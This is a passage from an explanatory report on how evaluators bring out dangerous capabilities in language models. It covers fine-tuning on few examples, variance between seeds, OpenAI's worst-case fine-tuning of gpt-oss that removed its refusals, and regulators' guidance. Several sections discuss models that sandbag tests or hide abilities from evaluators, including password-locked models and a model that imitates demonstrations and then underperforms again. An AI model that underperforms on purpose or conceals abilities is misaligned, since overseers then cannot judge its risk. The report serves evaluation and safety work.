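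*No Second Run* reports a real crossing on BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. At the first measurement, after 55 training steps, the paper's own model, 801-30B-A3B, scored 31.32 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.04. The slope was 8.62 for 801 and 3.33 for Qwen. Based on those scores and slopes, 801 should overtake Qwen near step 2,450, but it was ahead at every shared measurement from step 697. A single early score is a poor substitute for the fitted starting value, and a straight line may not describe the early steps well.

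On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Qwen3 scored zero in the first three measurements and reached only 8.76 by step 1,922. Because the score stayed at zero before climbing, the slope of the straight line fitted to it, 5.03, probably understates how fast Qwen3 was learning by the end.

The developers also fine-tuned copies saved during 801's pretraining. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average direct score stayed near 61, but the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion, the fine-tuned average rose from 70.54 to 72.93, while the direct score again barely moved. Adaptation may therefore show progress that direct evaluation misses, although the two averages cover different benchmarks and the developers didn't repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds. Each fine-tuning run used billions of tokens, so fine-tuning on a few examples might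 not show the same progress.

### Sudden gains depend partly on luck

Two training runs with the same design and data can differ in their seed, the number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low.

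The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually as the models grew. But a series with one model per size could jump when it moved from the low-scoring group to the high-scoring one. In a similar counting task, another series improved smoothly. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss, so a strict pass mark didn't create them.

Repeating the full training of a large language model is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and trained it further, 80 times. When 10% of the training text came from MMLU, some runs scored near zero on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about chance or better in every run. The setup is artificial, and much of the difference between runs came from whether the model had relearned the answer format.

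Ordinary pretraining shows a similar effect. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it at widely different times. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size succeeded, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

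The ability appeared when certain attention heads began attending to the right parts of the text. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint saved just before the jump, which recovered most of the improvement. A model that fails can therefore be very close to succeeding, which may be one reason a little fine-tuning can help so much.

### Forecasts from one model per size

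Suppose the chance that a training run learns a skill rises steadily over four model sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size. The last column gives the chance that the skill seems to emerge at that size, meaning that the model of that size and all larger ones learn it and all smaller ones fail to.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the skill seems to emerge here |
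|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 2% |
| Second | 30% | 15% |
| Third | 60% | 34% |
| Largest | 90% | 23% |

In about a quarter of such series, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Every series has the same underlying trend, so an evaluator who sees only one can easily mistake a chance result for a threshold.

Snell and colleagues fitted their law to fine-tuned copies from a single 3-billion-parameter pretraining run and checked it against one series of larger models. Their ranges cover uncertainty in the fit but not variation between pretraining seeds, so the range of 250 to 500 billion parameters for APPS is probably too narrow. Testing more support sets wouldn't reveal this variation, because every fine-tuned copy comes from the same pretraining run.

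Their method also assumes that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the training loss varied smoothly across seeds, but the results on MMLU formed separate groups. The assumption held for the three sizes of OpenLLaMA, though, perhaps because a benchmark with many questions averages out chance differences in individual skills. Averaging can't help if one skill, such as handling the answer format, affects every question.

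Training several small models with different seeds would help, but averaging their scores can mislead. If three runs score 0%, 0% and 60%, the average of 20% matches none of them. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the chance of success separately from the score of a successful run. Developers usually train their largest model only once, so even a perfect forecast would give them only the probability that this run succeeds and its likely score if it does.

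Fine-tuning on enough data may make results depend less on the random seed. When more than 20% of the training text came from MMLU, all 80 of Zhao and colleagues' small models scored around chance or better. But the emergence law relies most on the smallest support sets that still produce some success, where the seed probably matters most.

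## Using the result in a safety decision

Suppose a developer decides in advance that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can score 70% on a test of a dangerous skill. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on a few examples, and it scores 58%. This shows that someone who can train the model can reach about 58%. But the developer wants to know whether anyone could reach 70%, and the result doesn't rule that out.

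A score above the threshold is easier to use than one below it. If fine-tuning on a few examples raises the model's score to 75%, anyone else who can fine-tune the model can probably do the same. If the score is below the threshold, the evaluator needs a separate argument that neither attackers nor the model itself will do better after release.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines that argument and divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden flaws a model puts into a company's code each month, and builds a test that resembles the harmful work. The evaluator then gets the model to score as high as possible on the test and uses the score to estimate the harm. Fine-tuning only helps with getting the score. If the test is a quiz and the harm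 would come from months of laboratory work, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the adapted model's score is accurate.

### Standing in for an attacker

To estimate the most that attackers could do with a model, evaluators take their place and try to get as much out of it as they can. The estimate holds if the evaluators are at least as capable as the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled, so the terrorists will probably fail at whatever the contractors fail at.

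Using the result in a safety decision gets harder if fine-tuning methods improve after the test. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test every few months and tighten access if the score rises. A developer that publishes the weights can't recall them, and no test team can do in advance all the work that researchers will later do on them.

An evaluator who trains a model on 16 examples for 80 steps simulates an attacker with very little data and computing power. If a plausible attacker has much more of both, the adapted score is closer to the minimum that attacker could achieve with the model than to the maximum.

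### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect data on harmful subjects and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

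They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mix of public and internal datasets. The model was furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. They made a new dataset for this skill by having another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into real procedures.

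The released model scored 0% on a set of long questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in procedures, even with the extra data.

OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal biology tests. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

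For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden string by breaking into a program or decoding a file. The model's score on harder, professional challenges rose slightly, but the change was within chance variation. On simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero without hints. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions and two ways of using repeated attempts, but none of these added more than four points.

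According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is much better evidence than a low score from a few examples, because the attacker was realistic and the training was extensive. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The comparison also depends on OpenAI's rating of o3. If the tests had missed some of o3's ability, they could have missed the same ability in gpt-oss.

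Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that releasing it would add little risk. But they warn that a series of releases could each add little risk and together reach a dangerous level, so developers should also consider the absolute risk.

### When the model itself might do better

A model could also perform better in real use than in the test without anyone modifying it, for example because it sandbagged the test. Redwood Research considers two ways of ruling this out.

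The easier way is to prompt a *helpful-only* model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. The developer has to list the reasons the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, and argue that the training removed them. This argument is plausible if the model is reluctant across many kinds of request, because the training will include some of them. It is much less plausible if the model underperforms on just one dangerous test, so the developer needs separate evidence that this isn't happening. Redwood Research thought the models that existed when it wrote weren't capable of such targeted sandbagging, but developers would have to check this again for each new generation.

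The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This argument depends on three assumptions:

- If the model underperforms on the test items, it also underperforms on the training items.
- Underperforming on the training items increases the loss or lowers the reward.
- Training removes the underperformance that it penalises, and the improvement carries over to the test items and to real use.

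In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing study, the argument held for Cedar, one of the two underperforming models, because its training examples came from the same tests on which it underperformed. The argument failed for the other, Oak, when the researchers trained it on a reasoning problem. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, so the first assumption was false.

Choosing the training tasks at random doesn't fully solve Oak's problem. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model underperforms only on a task about secretly cooperating with other models, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the training may not affect the model's performance on it.

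The second assumption fails if the demonstrations are worse than the model's best work, as with the weak demonstrators in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. The third can fail if a model can distinguish its own writing from a demonstrator's. It might then imitate the demonstrations during training and go back to underperforming when it writes a long answer itself. As a possible remedy, Redwood Research mentions mixing human and model text irregularly in the demonstrations so that the model can't predict who wrote the next word.

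Developers can test these assumptions on password-locked models, but only for abilities they already know how to observe, so the tests can't cover an ability that nobody has managed to bring out.

### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for their models. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

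| Developer and model | Reported methods |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts, better prompts, tools, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, prompts, helpful-only versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated attempts, tools, prompts, supporting software for long tasks |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

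None of the entries lists fine-tuning on the dangerous task, although OpenAI had done this for gpt-oss in the same year. Training a helpful-only version changes the weights, but its purpose is to stop refusals, so it may not bring out an ability the model hides in some other way.

Reports on Anthropic's 2026 models describe similar methods. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns and found it well below the level needed to run one by itself. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier model's safety report, quotes a check for sandbagging in which another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version. It looked for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that the model was considering either. Deliberate mistakes are harder to spot than refusals because they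 may look just like honest ones.

Although none of these examples involves training on the dangerous task, Anthropic did fine-tune Claude 3 on demonstrations for its tests of dangerous knowledge.

Thresholds can be as unclear as methods. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists work on difficult scenarios with the model's help. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but says Anthropic should make clear what result would have crossed it. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

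OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology evaluations for its High level from those for the more serious Critical level. This at least shows which level each test is meant to inform.

### What regulators and evaluators recommend

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most specific official requirements on elicitation. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and developers can show that they comply in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later.

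Companies that sign the code agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The code gives fine-tuning, prompting, tools and extra computation as examples of suitable methods. The methods a company uses must match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model, including any tools it will have. A company whose customers can only send prompts might therefore argue that prompting is enough. That would be hard to argue for a model with published weights, since attackers can fine-tune it.

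A more detailed procedure comes from METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models. METR recommends at least some basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and works independently. The evaluator then practises on a development set of tasks and sorts the remaining failures by cause:

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or stops early with plenty of its budget left | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
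| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step and runs out of budget | Fix it, or leave it after a reasonable attempt on the development set |

Counting some failed runs as successes can make the score too high, but overestimating a model's dangerous abilities is safer than underestimating them. METR recommends that evaluators end by stating that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses that it has not tested.

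METR (2024) found that OpenAI's training had raised GPT-4's score on a set of tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's better prompts, tools and extra computation added only 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Basic training may therefore matter more than later refinements, though the experiment tested only one old model on a small set of tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing study goes further than METR and advises training the model on the tested task itself. This advice fits the evidence from locked models better, because basic instruction-following training might not have revealed Oak's hacking ability.

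### Evaluators without the weights

Many outside evaluators can only send prompts to a model. They can put examples in the prompt, sample many answers and give the model tools, but they can't fine-tune it, add noise to its weights or limit how many parameters change. They therefore can't produce an adapted score or run most of the checks of whether training taught the model the ability.

A fine-tuning service solves only part of this problem. The developer still chooses the training method and the available settings, and may reject training data about weapons. The evaluator also can't confirm exactly what the service did.

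The evaluator can also write the training examples, keep the test items secret, and have the developer run the training. Under the EU code, signatories give evaluation teams the access they need, which can include the model's internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about deeper access, which can make it easier to steal a model or work out how the company built it.

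An evaluator who can only use prompts should report that no prompt they tried reached the threshold. This is weak evidence about what an attacker with the weights could do, especially for programming, since fine-tuning was the only method that recovered the hidden coding ability in *The Elicitation Game*.

### Short demonstrations and long tasks

Sixteen short question-and-answer examples say little about tasks that take hours and involve tools. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model has to get every step right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of finishing is

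$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

If better elicitation raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the chance of finishing becomes

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$$

A test of single steps would show a gain of only 4 points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for chance. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the exact numbers will differ. But short demonstrations don't teach a model to correct mistakes or show whether it can.

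Most of gpt-oss's failures on the hacking challenges were of this general kind. It wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Training it on hundreds of full-length challenges barely helped, so training it on a few short answers would be unlikely to fix these problems.

Human demonstrations of long tasks can also teach a model the wrong strategy. Redwood Research notes that models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A model trained to work like the experts might do worse than one that makes many quick attempts.

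### A worked report

The following report is for an invented model. The test has 400 written questions about finding faults in laboratory procedures, and the developer set the danger threshold at 70% before testing. The margins are 95% intervals that account for the choice of test questions and, for results that use examples, the choice of examples.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct score, no examples | 35 ± 5% |
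| Prompted score, 16 examples in the prompt | 41 ± 6% |
| Adapted score, 16 examples | 58 ± 7% |
| Adapted score, all 80 examples, one run | 61% |
| Source of the examples | 80 answers written by two specialists, split into five sets of 16; a third specialist judged 75 correct |
| Control: answers shuffled among the 16 questions | 37 ± 6% |
| Control: comparable normal model, before and after training | 34% and 37%, a gain of 3 ± 7 points |
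| Cost | 120 hours of specialists' time to write the answers, 64 processor-hours for 16 training runs |

At $100 an hour for the specialists and $3 an hour for the processors, the examples cost $12,000 and the training cost $192, so trying several other fine-tuning methods on the same examples would cost little.

The tested model gained 23 points and the normal model gained 3. The difference is 20 points, plus or minus about 9, so the examples probably didn't teach most of the skill. The evidence permits this sentence:

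> Training on 16 expert answers raised the model's score from 35% to about 58%, which is below the 70% threshold. The model probably had much of this ability before this training. The evaluator did not test larger training efforts or long tasks with tools.

The result doesn't show that the model cannot reach 70%. The interval's upper end is 65%, only 5 points below the threshold, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that another method would work better, as prompting did on two of the locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. An example safety framework from METR (2025) includes a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, and 5 points is probably too small here. The result also doesn't show that the model was sandbagging, since an unfamiliar answer format could have lowered its direct score.

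Now suppose the normal model had improved from 34% to 55%. It would have gained 21 points, and the difference between the two gains would be only 2 points, plus or minus about 9. The sentence would then become:

> Training on 16 expert answers raised the model's score from 35% to about 58%, which is below the 70% threshold. A comparable normal model gained nearly as much, so the result does not show whether the model already had this ability. The evaluator did not test larger training efforts or long tasks with tools.

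If the developer plans to publish the weights, this change in wording makes little difference, because attackers could reach 58% either way. The developer should run a much larger test before publishing, since an attacker like the one OpenAI imagined could use far more than 64 processor-hours.

The change matters more if users will only be able to send prompts. According to the original report, the model probably already had the ability, so a user might find a prompt that achieves most of the 58% score. According to the revised report, the examples may have taught the model the skill, so the best-supported estimate of what users can achieve is the prompted score of 41%, unless they can teach the model the same method in a longer prompt.
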